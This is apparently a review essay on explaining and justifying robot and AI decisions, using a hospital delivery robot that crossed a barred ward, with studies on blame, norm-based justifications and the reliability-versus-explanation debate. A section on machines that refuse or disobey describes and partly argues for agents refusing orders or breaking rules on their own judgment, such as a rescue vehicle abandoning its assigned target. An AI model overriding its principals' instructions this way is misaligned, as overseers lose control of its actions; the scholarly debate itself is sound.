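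The low ratings for counterfactuals need not count against Miller, because the "why" question was itself a request for a contrast with other actions. They do conflict with an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, which Gyevnar and colleagues discuss. A program judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and people found a counterfactual ("if the person had drunk 3 units") more satisfying than an account of what had caused the result. Gyevnar and colleagues suspect that people treat a car in traffic as an agent, but not a program that applies a simple rule. If they are right, the case for giving people a system's reasons is stronger for robots and vehicles than for credit scores.

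Whether the writer had been thinking of a human driver or a self-driving car made no detectable difference to the ratings. This is good evidence that people write about the two in the same way, but weaker evidence that listeners want the same from both, because every rater was asked about a self-driving car.

Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that a satisfying explanation may not help anyone predict what the car will do next. Knowing a system's purpose should arguably help, because an aim persists when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. A nurse who knows that the robot is trying to deliver blood on time can expect it to look for another route if she locks the ward. But she can't work out from this aim how late the blood must be before the robot enters her ward, because that depends on the planner's penalties.

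The paper also warns that a company could describe an accident in terms of what the car "wanted" and so draw attention away from the people who designed it.

### Ratings of a household robot's explanations

In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) tested whether people want to hear a robot's beliefs, its goals or both. They asked 468 people in the UK to read about 28 actions by an imaginary household robot, such as preparing a meal, and to rate from 1 to 7 how useful an explanation was for understanding each one. Some explanations gave the robot's belief (it was close to a usual mealtime), some gave its goal, some gave both, and some just restated the action.

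Each participant saw seven explanations of each type, so the highest possible total for a type was 49. The median total was 42 for beliefs and goals combined, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements. The combined type had the highest total, or tied for it, for 64% of participants. The difference between beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. Beliefs did come out ahead of goals in a second analysis, which subtracted each person's total for restatements, but subtracting the same number from both totals can't change which type a person prefers.

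Most personal characteristics affected ratings of several types of explanation at once, although the researchers had expected some kinds of people to favour beliefs and others to favour goals. People who considered the robot rational rated all three types of reason higher, and people who liked the robot rated even the restatements higher. Those who saw it as autonomous gave higher ratings to explanations that included a belief, but not to goals alone. People who were anxious about the robot saw less advantage in reasons over restatements. How much someone enjoyed hard thinking made no detectable difference.

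These results support giving people the belief and the goal together. They don't show that reasons are better than operational transparency, because no explanation in the study described how the robot worked. The only alternative to reasons was a sentence that contained no new information. People may also have preferred the combined explanations simply because they contained more information than a belief or a goal alone.

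### The double-standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues consider which explanations people can fairly demand, as distinct from which ones they like to hear. They point out that people are opaque too. Nobody, including the judge, can trace how her brain produced a sentencing decision. When she explains the decision, people accept an account of her beliefs and goals and don't expect one of her neurons. If this is enough for a human decision, Zerilli and colleagues argue, it is a double standard to demand the inner workings of a machine that makes the same decision. They would ask the machine for an explanation at the level of Dennett's intentional stance, which explains behavior in terms of beliefs and goals.

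The argument is strong against people who won't use a system until they understand every parameter. It is much weaker against a request for a live display or a short list of rules, which developers can easily provide. Investigators read an aircraft's flight recorder even though they have no comparable record of the pilot's thoughts, and people accept that difference.

The human standard also depends on people seeing the world in much the same way, which often lets them tell when a colleague's stated reason is odd. Thellman and de Graaf note that robots perceive the world differently, and that people may not readily understand a robot's perspective. The human standard is modest even so, because people are often wrong about their own motives, as Zerilli and colleagues accept. A hospital might reasonably want a higher standard for a robot whose software makes the same choice in a thousand wards.

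### Answering for a decision

Treating machines and people alike also doesn't show that reasons give people what they wanted from an explanation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make this objection to Zerilli's paper and others in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They base their own argument on the need for a person who can properly be held responsible when a decision wrongs somebody.

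Baum and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If the system decides alone, April has been wronged and may have nobody to blame, because even careful developers may have been unable to foresee this output. Baum and colleagues would therefore often leave the final decision to a person, here a human resources manager called Herbert. But this is not enough, because people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is not responsible for the electrocution. Likewise, if Herbert follows an accredited system with a hidden bias, he knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. If he could see that the system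 relied on her university, hobbies and postcode, he would at least have grounds for suspicion.

Herbert's position is worst when he and the system disagree. Suppose he puts April among the top three candidates, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whichever judgment he follows. Baum and colleagues present this as a dilemma, because the system adds nothing to Herbert's decision when it agrees with him, and he can't decide responsibly without an explanation when it disagrees, which is when it could improve his decision.

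If Herbert knew the system's reasons, he could find out what the disagreement is about. He and the system may differ over a fact, such as how much experience April has, or over how much a fact counts and whether it counts for or against her. A counterfactual is less useful. In another version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system reports that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert still doesn't know whether the system counted the bribe against her or only stopped counting Yale in her favor, and he might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

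Likewise, a nurse who had to approve each crossing of the ward could distinguish a mistake about the lift from a disagreement about the infection risk, and could refuse for either reason.

The dilemma is overstated on both sides. When two judges agree independently, each has more reason to be confident, so a system can be useful even when it agrees with Herbert. An unexplained disagreement can prompt him to interview April again or ask a colleague. He could also follow either his own judgment or the system's, depending on which has the better track record. Baum and colleagues concede this where the records differ, but reply that the records may be equally good, and that in hiring it is hard to establish who was right. They also accept that some decisions, such as those a car makes when it is about to crash, leave no time for explanations. They ultimately claim that reasons are particularly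 well suited to the task, but allow that other kinds of explanation could do it.

They still have to get reasons out of a learned model. They count any information that plays the right part in producing the output as a motivating reason, whether or not the system is aware of anything, and they insist that an explanation name what actually contributed. Where a network is too complex for that, they suggest building a simpler model that behaves like it in similar cases and taking the reasons from that model, much as LIME does with features. Rudin's objection to surrogate models applies here too, since the simpler model can give the same recommendation using different information. If it does, Herbert would resolve the disagreement by weighing considerations that the system never used, and would take responsibility for a decision he still didn't understand.

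## The view that a broken norm needs a justification

Herbert wanted the system's reasons so that he could make a decision, but the nurse on the closed ward is asking about something the robot has already done. It crossed the ward even though the hospital had barred it from doing so to protect her patients. *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, by Voiklis and Malle, explains how such a ban differs from a habit or a goal. People who treat an instruction as a norm believe that enough members of their community follow it, and that enough of them expect and demand that others do the same. An odd choice of corridor would only have surprised the nurse, but entering the barred ward also violated a demand.

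### From a broken norm to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, point out that people feel a nagging need to ask "why?" about many events, but especially about bad ones. Their Path Model of Blame sets out what people consider before they blame someone:

1. They notice an event that violates a norm.
2. They decide whether an agent caused it. If no person or group did, they may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
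3. They decide whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. If so, they weigh the agent's reasons. Good reasons leave little blame, while selfish or vengeful ones increase it.
5. If not, they consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it.

People can skip steps when they already know the answer. If they hear that a man forgot his wife's birthday, they know at once that he didn't mean to and that he should have remembered.

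To test the order, the researchers gave people short reports of bad events and let them ask for more information. People mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and then about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. The same order appeared when people had only two seconds to accept or refuse an offered piece of information. In another experiment, participants read about events that most people take to be accidents, such as Eric breaking Monica's arm. They updated their judgments more slowly when they then learned the agent's reasons than when they learned whether the agent could have prevented the harm. This fits the idea that people consider different information when they judge intentional and unintentional acts.

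There is much less evidence about obligation, because most studies use stories in which the agent obviously had one. Other psychologists doubt that people are this orderly. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people react to a harmful event spontaneously and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame. If he is right, a nurse who is already angry may give a good justification less credit than it deserves. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that people may go back and forth between blame, causes and what might have happened instead. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the Path Model, concedes that people demand less evidence before blaming outsiders or those of low status. That paper is about people, but a robot might well be in both groups.

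In the model, a justification differs from an excuse. Suppose a driver hits the car beside him. "You were in my blind spot" is an excuse, because he is claiming that the collision was an accident he couldn't prevent. "I was trying not to hit the little girl in the crosswalk" is a justification, because he admits that he swerved on purpose and gives an acceptable reason. A sensible belief can justify an act even if it is false, but more harmful acts need stronger reasons. The hospital robot could therefore have a justification even if the lift was running, as long as it had good reason to believe the lift wasn't.

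On this account, a justification has to cite a normative reason that was also the agent's motivating reason. If the robot's planner had never received the urgent label, a spokesperson could not justify the robot's action by citing the urgency of the blood, because that urgency would have played no part in the robot's decision.

### Where information about the mechanism helps

The Path Model also shows which of the nurse's questions a record of the robot's workings can answer.

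| Question | What settles it on the ward | What the record adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did something break a norm? | The hospital's ban and the robot's path | The robot's path |
| Did an agent cause it? | Whether the robot drove itself or a porter pushed it | The answer |
| Was it intentional? | Whether the planner had the ban on its map and chose the route anyway | The answer, if planners can act intentionally |
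| If so, were the reasons good enough? | The robot's aim and beliefs, and how they compare with the risk of infection | Which considerations counted, but not what they should have counted for |
| If not, should the robot have prevented it? | The duties the hospital gave it | Very little |
| Could it have prevented it? | Its sensors, brakes and map data | Most of the answer |

Operational transparency works well here, especially when a robot breaks a rule by accident. If its brakes failed, the nurse can learn nearly everything she needs from an engineer's report and has little use for the robot's aims. She also needs a record of the mechanism to establish that the crossing was deliberate, since from the corridor she couldn't distinguish a robot that entered by mistake from one that considered the ban and entered anyway. But she can't learn from the record whether meeting the deadline was worth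 the risk to her patients, because that depends on standards that she and the hospital hold.

One objection is that nobody can sensibly blame a robot. Malle and colleagues themselves restrict blame to agents who can understand and remember norms and change their behaviour accordingly. If the robot doesn't qualify, the nurse may still blame the people who built it or bought it. Whoever is to blame, she and the hospital must also decide whether to let the robot cross again, and to do so they need to know what it weighed against the ban.

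### Causal, purposive and justificatory demands

Arnold and colleagues think that people can demand to know what caused a social robot's action, what its purpose was, and what justified it. They think the robot must answer each of these demands with an accurate account of how it made its decision.

A causal account describes the processes inside a robot and the picture of the world it acted on. Arnold and colleagues discuss a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to litter. During a fight, a bystander pressed its buttons to call the police, but pressing them didn't call the police, and the robot kept patrolling. It could at least have explained what its job was and who had the authority to redirect it.

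A purposive account explains an action by the plan it was part of. It lets people work out what the robot would have done in other circumstances. For example, if someone had put a ball in the opposite corner, the robot would have looked for it there. Arnold and colleagues distinguish this from predicting the robot's behavior, which people can sometimes do without knowing whether the purpose they attribute to it exists anywhere in its software.

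A justificatory account identifies the norms that a robot considered and why it kept or broke them. If a robot with a low battery stops because a child is standing in front of its charger, an onlooker who doesn't know about the child will think the robot has failed to recharge. Some robots can't give such an account because they have no representation of the relevant norm. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for a crossing light blocked the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed to get off the street. The robot had no representation of blocking someone's way, so its designers could only promise to change its map afterwards.

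Arnold and colleagues use this last demand against post hoc interpretations of opaque systems. If we say that a robot broke one norm for the sake of another, we are claiming that the second norm influenced its choice. An interpretation that only fits the robot's behaviour can't support this claim, because the behaviour might fit the norm just as well if the norm had played no part. In an example they borrow from the philosophy of science, someone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. They argue that if no norm guided the robot, an apology such as "I'm just trying to help" is manipulative, however well it fits the robot's behaviour.

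This shows that a good fit isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out a successful later investigation. An engineer could delete the ban from the map, run the same delivery again and see whether the robot's route changes. If it does, she has learned after the event that the ban made a difference. She still wouldn't know whether the robot treated the ban as a rule protecting patients or as one more factor to weigh against using that corridor. She could look this up for the planner in the example, but for a trained network she would need evidence about its internal workings.

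Authors also disagree about whether a justification has to describe the real decision. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey article's view that a justification gives the reasons a decision is good, but "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". On this view, a sound defence that someone thought of later would qualify. Arnold and colleagues worry about such defences. They write that "explanations are not justifications", and that the point of citing norms is to describe accurately why the robot acted, not to clear it of blame. The nurse can then judge whether the norms it followed were the right ones. Their requirement seems better for her purposes, since a defence unconnected to the decision doesn't help her predict what the robot will do next time.

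### A robot that can afford one of two items

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that meets these demands in a very small world. An imaginary robot is shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has enough money for only one. It can also leave with items it hasn't paid for.

The researchers wrote the robot's two rules in a form of temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true over time. **G** means "always", **F** means "at some point", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

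- Rule 1: ⟨o⟩. **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)). Never leave the store while holding an object you have not bought.
- Rule 2: ⟨o⟩. **F** (leave ∧ holding(o)). Leave the store holding as many of the objects as possible.

The ⟨o⟩ at the front makes the program count violations object by object, so stealing two things is twice as bad as stealing one. The main options then compare as follows.

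| Course of action | Violations of rule 1 | Violations of rule 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the glasses and leave (what the robot did) | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and take the glasses without paying | 1 | 0 |
| Take both without paying | 2 | 0 |

Each rule also has a priority, 1 for the rule against stealing and 0 for the shopping rule. Avoiding violations of a lower-priority rule, however many, cannot justify violating a higher-priority one. The robot therefore compares the rule 1 column first and uses the rule 2 column only to break ties. This eliminates both kinds of theft. Buying one object is better than leaving with nothing, and the choice between the glasses and the watch is arbitrary.

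This result depends on the priorities, because rules that share a priority trade off according to their weights. If both rules had the same priority and a weight of 1, the weighted violations would total 0 + 1 = 1 for buying the glasses and 1 + 0 = 1 for buying the watch while stealing the glasses. The robot would rank the two options equally.

To answer a "why" question, the program looks for another course of action on which the thing in question would not have happened. There are three possible results:

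- The thing didn't happen in the first place. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
- No other course was possible. If someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
- Another course was possible. The program finds the best one and compares its violations with those of the real one.

Suppose the owner asks, "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?" The fact to explain is that there is some object the robot never left with, or in symbols, ∃x. **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(x)). This would have been false only if the robot had left with both objects. Since it could pay for only one, it would have had to steal at least one, so the best alternative violates rule 1 once and rule 2 not at all. With the more important rule first, the robot's actual course scores (0, 1) and the alternative scores (1, 0).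 The actual course is better because its first number is lower, and the missing watch does not affect the comparison.

The robot answers that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules". If the owner asks how it could have done that, it says it could have picked up both objects, bought the watch and left. If she asks which rules it would have broken, it says it would have left with glasses it had not bought. If she asks why that would have been worse, it says leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

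The program's answers also reveal when a choice was arbitrary. When someone asks why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and that it would then have bought the watch. A program designed only to sound convincing might have made up a preference for glasses.

These answers are faithful because the program compares the two courses of action by the same rules and priorities the robot used to choose its plan. Arnold and colleagues describe a later version in which users can also change the rules. The owner can tell the robot to suppose that it didn't have to bring everything home. It replies that it would have left the store and broken no rules, and she can make the change permanent by saying "make it so". The nurse could use this to check whether a stricter ban would keep the robot off her ward, although the hospital would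 want to decide who may give such orders.

The phrase "more important rules" would fit the hospital robot less well, because its planner weighs minutes against the ban instead of ranking one above the other.

The robot can't explain why stealing is worse than disappointing a customer, because its programmers supplied that ranking. This hardly matters in the shop, where almost everyone would agree with the ranking, but it matters on the ward, where the nurse disputes it. The shop is also an easy case because the robot obeys the serious rule and breaks only the minor one. A robot that had stolen a drug to save a life would be a harder test of the method.

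### How people rated the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues showed dialogues with the shopping robot to people recruited online, 89 of whom provided usable data. Each person read five dialogues and rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the program's answers with two alternatives. Terse answers, which they wrote by hand, gave no details, as in "The alternative was impossible". Literal answers had the same content as the program's but translated the formulas word for word, producing phrases such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

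| What people rated | Overall difference | Program against literal answers | Program against terse answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligibility: "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | F(2, 86) = 14.26, p < .001 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Mental model: "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | F(2, 86) = 16.82, p < .001 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trust: "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | F(2, 86) = 5.70, p = .005 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

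The program's answers got the best ratings on all three measures. The style of answer accounted for about 25% of the variation in intelligibility, 28% for the mental model and 12% for trust. The paper says the study confirmed its hypothesis about trust, but the difference in trust between the program's answers and the terse ones did not reach the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

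The study supports giving people a specific alternative in readable English. It doesn't show that they need norms rather than mechanisms or motives, because all three versions appealed to rules and none described the robot's planner or its aims alone. The mental model rating also measured whether people felt that they understood the robot. Nobody had to predict what it would do in a different shop. (Later experiments compare justifications with other kinds of answer after a machine has broken a norm.)

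### What the method takes for granted

The program works because each action in the shop has one certain outcome, and the robot has information about all of these outcomes and can observe the whole state of the world. A real robot on its way to an operating theatre can't predict for certain whether the lift will be back in two minutes. Kasenberg and colleagues note that when outcomes are uncertain, answering a single "why" question might require many alternative courses of action instead of one. They leave the problem of explaining a bad result caused by chance to further research.

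The method also assumes that the robot always does the best thing by its own rules, so the program never considers whether the alternative was better. This is an odd kind of accountability, because the robot can report that it broke a rule but can't detect that it chose badly. If it had miscounted its money, it would repeat the error and report that buying both objects was impossible. A person who had to justify a decision might notice the mistake while defending it.

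Above all, somebody has to write down the rules and rank them. Arnold and colleagues chose temporal logic partly because people can read such rules and correct them. They think this would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, if the robot's objectives existed only in a reward function or in representations it had learned. A reward function scores how well a learning system is doing. Developers can include a penalty for theft in that score, but the trained network won't contain an entry for theft that a program could look up and compare with other entries. The network also may not have found the best policy. The shopping robot's answer depends on having both the entries to compare and the best policy, so the same answer from a learned system would be a guess.

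Even explicit rules are hard to keep consistent. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) notes that people regularly add exceptions to their norms and override earlier ones, which keeps creating conflicts. The hospital might bar robots from the ward, later exempt emergencies, and then exclude some emergencies during an outbreak. Each change could require a new rule or a new ranking. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lets stakeholders' arguments defeat a norm in particular circumstances. In its example, a rule forbids stopping on the road, but a taxi may be exempt so that it can let passengers in and out. An exempt taxi that stops has not violated the rule. This is closer to how people argue about rules, but the designers have to anticipate the arguments.

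### Machines that refuse or disobey

A machine may also have to justify refusing an order. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists the conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. The robot has to know how to carry out the order, be physically able to, and be free to do so now. Its role must also oblige it to obey, and the action must not violate a norm. If the robot refuses, the condition that failed explains why. The last two conditions rule out some orders that the robot could easily carry out. In one example, a contractor asks for another plank, and a robot that doesn't understand property tears one off the neighbour's fence.

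People sometimes give way to a robot that objects. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a small robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. The robot protested and eventually showed signs of distress. Between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals. They may have stopped because they felt sorry for it rather than because they found its reasons convincing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark that separates these two explanations somewhat better. A supervisor asks a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it, and people rate an unsafe attempt, a refusal that expresses worry, and a refusal that offers to fetch a dolly.

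Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, go further and argue that there is no point in building machines that can refuse unless they can also give considered reasons. What counts as an adequate reason depends on the grounds for refusing:

- A machine that can't do the task should provide a record of what it tried and what happened.
- A machine that refuses for safety should provide a safety analysis.
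- A machine with more urgent work should show how it ranks its responsibilities, as when a nurse robot leaves a request for water to help a patient whose heart is failing.
- A machine that refuses because of a norm should cite the norm and the reasons for which the norm exists.

The shopping robot couldn't meet the requirement about norms. To meet it, a robot that refused to enter the nurse's ward would have to mention infection as well as the ban. Someone who knew that the ward was empty that day could then point out that the reason didn't apply.

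Slavkovik and colleagues also propose that people should be able to overrule some refusals. A user may overrule a robot's refusal when the danger is to herself, but not when the robot is protecting bystanders, because they can't consent to the risk. She may also overrule a refusal to do something illegal or unethical if she understands the violation and accepts liability for it. This last permission is hard to reconcile with the reasoning about bystanders, because one of the paper's examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, and the recipients haven't consented either.

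Designers must also decide which grounds for disobeying an order are acceptable. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares simulated rescue vehicles that have orders to save a man called John and may come across another person, Sheila, on the way. The "utilitarian" vehicle adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, with further penalties for time and hazards. It turns aside because having Sheila on board would raise the score, and John's deadline then passes. The calculation stops when the vehicle picks her up, so it leaves out a death that the delay causes later. The "dutiful" vehicle first checks whether it could rescue Sheila and still save John. It can't, so it goes to John and then rescues a third person, Max.

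A "deontic" vehicle, which avoids hazard zones and never looks for extra people to rescue, takes the same safe route to John as the dutiful one. An observer who saw only that journey could justify both vehicles' behaviour in the same way. But if there had been time, the dutiful vehicle would have stopped for Sheila, while the deontic one would have driven past her. It is therefore important to know which justification is true, even when the behaviour is identical and correct.

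Language models can easily produce a justification in fluent English without any ranked rules. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built simulated pedestrians and drivers that run on such models and may break traffic rules in an emergency. Before each decision, the model scores how legitimate a violation would be from 1 to 100, based on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether some permitted action would achieve the same result. If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must obey. The model also writes a justification, which is stored in the agent's memory. Human raters found these agents more plausible than ordinary agents, which don't use this procedure. Agents that lacked the legitimacy check made the same sort of mistakes as the ordinary ones.

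The question about permitted alternatives would have been useful for the hospital robot, which never considered calling the ward desk. However, the paper's "hard gate" is an instruction in the model's prompt, so it works only as well as the model follows it. Each agent's threshold depends on its personality, with cautious characters needing a stronger justification than reckless ones. This is sensible in a simulation of human behaviour, but the nurse would not accept an adventurous personality as a reason for the robot to cross her ward. The written justification is also more text from the same model, so it is weaker evidence of what determined the decision than the shopping robot's count of violations.

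Someone therefore has to check the justifications that machines offer. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an institution could do this by recording every violation and asking the agent for its argument. If a driverless taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency, the institution may waive the fine. A taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time has no such justification and has to pay. If an agent breaks a rule publicly to protest against it and accepts the penalty, the institution imposes the penalty but also records the protest as a reason to review the rule. A waiver leaves the rule and the record of the violation in place, so the hospital could excuse one crossing without opening the ward to robots.

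Before accepting a justification, the institution checks that it is relevant to the violation, agrees with the agent's account of events and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. The hospital could confirm from its own records that the lift was out of service and that the theatre had marked the blood as urgent. Because the robot in the example uses a planner, the hospital could also confirm that these facts determined the route. If a trained network had chosen the route, the same checks would show that a good justification existed, but not that the robot had acted on it.

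## The view that tested reliability can replace explanation

If nobody can show which reasons a trained network acted on, a hospital might manage without knowing them. It could test the robot thoroughly, decide in advance which wards it may enter and when, and rely on it as it relies on a drug that has passed its trials. On this view, the nurse needs to see the test results and the policy, but not an explanation of each delivery.

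### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The comparison with drugs is central to London's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that patients got better. London also warns that persuasive theories about why a treatment should work have made it harder to find out that it didn't, sometimes with disastrous results. He thinks that where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one would leave some diseases undiagnosed.

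*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) makes the same point about paracetamol, and adds that a drug's trials reassure people only if they trust the institutions behind the trials. If the public thought the US drug regulator didn't care about patient safety, its approval would do little to reassure them. A nurse could likewise ask who tested the robot and whether they cared about her ward.

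Buijsman (2023) points out in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that the comparison overlooks the difference between a treatment and the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, for example because it helped patients with similar symptoms. Many AI systems help make such decisions or replace the person who makes them, so they are more like the doctor than the drug. London could answer that the doctor's reason is itself a track record. But the doctor chose a record that fits this patient, and "the system is usually right" gives no reason specific to the patient.

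Some defenders of the reliability view ask for more than a good test score. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes the position of Durán and Jongsma, who also require that a system's outputs be sound indicators for the decision in question. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might pass a technical test, but it would fail this requirement because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. The requirement is sensible, but nobody can apply it without knowing what the program takes as input, so even the reliability view needs a little operational transparency.

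### Robbins on decisions that need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He demands that his daughter explain why she hit her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. A general rule that AI must be explainable would therefore ban useful systems that make harmless decisions. Where a decision does need an explanation, Robbins would rule out opaque machine learning and allow only automation whose rules people have written.

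Robbins thinks this leaves plenty for opaque systems to do. One program monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and recognises an arrest 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins says it can't cause harm, since a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than before. But he admits in a footnote that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves, in which case the program could lead to a death. His other medical example, software that classifies moles, has a similar problem. He says a "malignant" label leads only to a biopsy. But a wrong "benign" label could leave a cancer untreated. It is hard to tell which decisions are harmless without knowing how people will use the output.

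Robbins also thinks that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. To check an explanation for a refused loan, a bank clerk has to know that debt is an acceptable consideration and height isn't. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, it could program them directly and wouldn't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow, and they are right. A law school might agree that only grades and an admission test should count, and still need a learning system to find the best way of combining them. Buijsman adds that people can often judge, for good reasons, whether someone drives well, even if they couldn't write down rules for driving.

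The rest of Robbins's argument doesn't depend on this catch, and it offers the hospital little support. He would not let an opaque network decide to enter a ward full of vulnerable patients, because doing so could hurt someone. He also would not accept the network's track record as a justification afterwards. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asked why, it would be absurd to answer that leaving it there was good because the best surgeon decided to.

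### Babic and colleagues on justifying the outcome

Babic and colleagues would allow opaque systems to make even serious decisions. They hold that people can trust a system they can't explain if it is reliable and there is a "sufficiently acceptable ethical justification" for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They argue that explaining how an algorithm predicted when a patient will die wouldn't settle whether to tell the patient, and that explaining how an algorithm allocated donated organs wouldn't settle whether the allocation was fair. Understanding can even reduce trust. People would trust a transparent and otherwise fair organ algorithm less once they understood that it marked down patients who drove red sports cars.

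Their main argument uses the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. Post hoc tools such as LIME are meant to reveal a system's motivating reasons but usually fail to. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can work out and debate without examining the system's inner workings. Similarly, an American appeal court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without investigating what actually motivated the judge. They concede that evidence of a bribe would be an exception.

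The comparison with courts gives Babic and colleagues less support than they need. A trial judge writes an opinion and has to stand by it, but a network that ranks patients writes nothing, so someone else has to justify its rankings. The view in the previous section required the norm in a justification to have guided the action, and an example from Robbins supports this. A chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced may happen to pick the best move, but nobody should take his advice about the next one. Babic and colleagues can reply that they also require reliability, and that a player who won for years this way would deserve to be followed. That reply works as long as new games resemble the old ones. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the highway. Buijsman notes that people generally discover such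 failures only through extensive testing.

Outcomes alone can still give people grounds to condemn a system. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue for kidneys in which the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 go to healthy Black patients in their twenties. Tom, who is Black and number 57, can object to this distribution without knowing how the algorithm works. But Babic and colleagues suggest that the distribution might be defensible if a coin toss decided the places, and whether one did is a fact about how the algorithm works.

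In another example, doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, and they turn away Black patients four times as often as white patients. The policy may be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but perhaps not if the measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Investigators could find out which is true by re-examining the patients the doctors turned away. They would need to know why the imbalance arose, but not what happened inside a model.

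Babic and colleagues don't think every output needs a justification. They think decisions about scarce medical care probably need one but a trading algorithm doesn't, and that in cases between these, people might apply for one. Babic and colleagues want humans to write the justifications, partly so that others can challenge the reasons given.

### Against a general right to an explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue against the idea that people are entitled to explanations. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on what citizens owe one another in public justification, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or less effective than some alternative at securing what people want from it. They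 also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also argues that the explanations people have moral grounds for wanting are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

Several legislatures have taken the other side and required explanations. The European rules behind the Dun & Bradstreet ruling are one example, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a Colorado law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, that requires explanations of consequential decisions. The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders there must give specific reasons when they reject a credit application. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such rights because they support informed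 self-advocacy. She argues that people need to know the rules to pursue their goals within them, and need to know what happened to get mistakes corrected.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Even if they are right, the nurse may be facing one of these cases. Her claim also differs from a loan applicant's because she is responsible for the patients the ban protects. A hospital could owe her an explanation because of her job, even if it doesn't owe one to everyone an algorithm affects.

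### Buijsman's answer: explain the final decision

Buijsman argues in the 2026 paper that high-risk uses of AI don't always require explanations of the system's outputs, but that people must be able to explain the final decision. He therefore advises against systems whose output is the same as the decision, or close to it, leaving the human only to check it.

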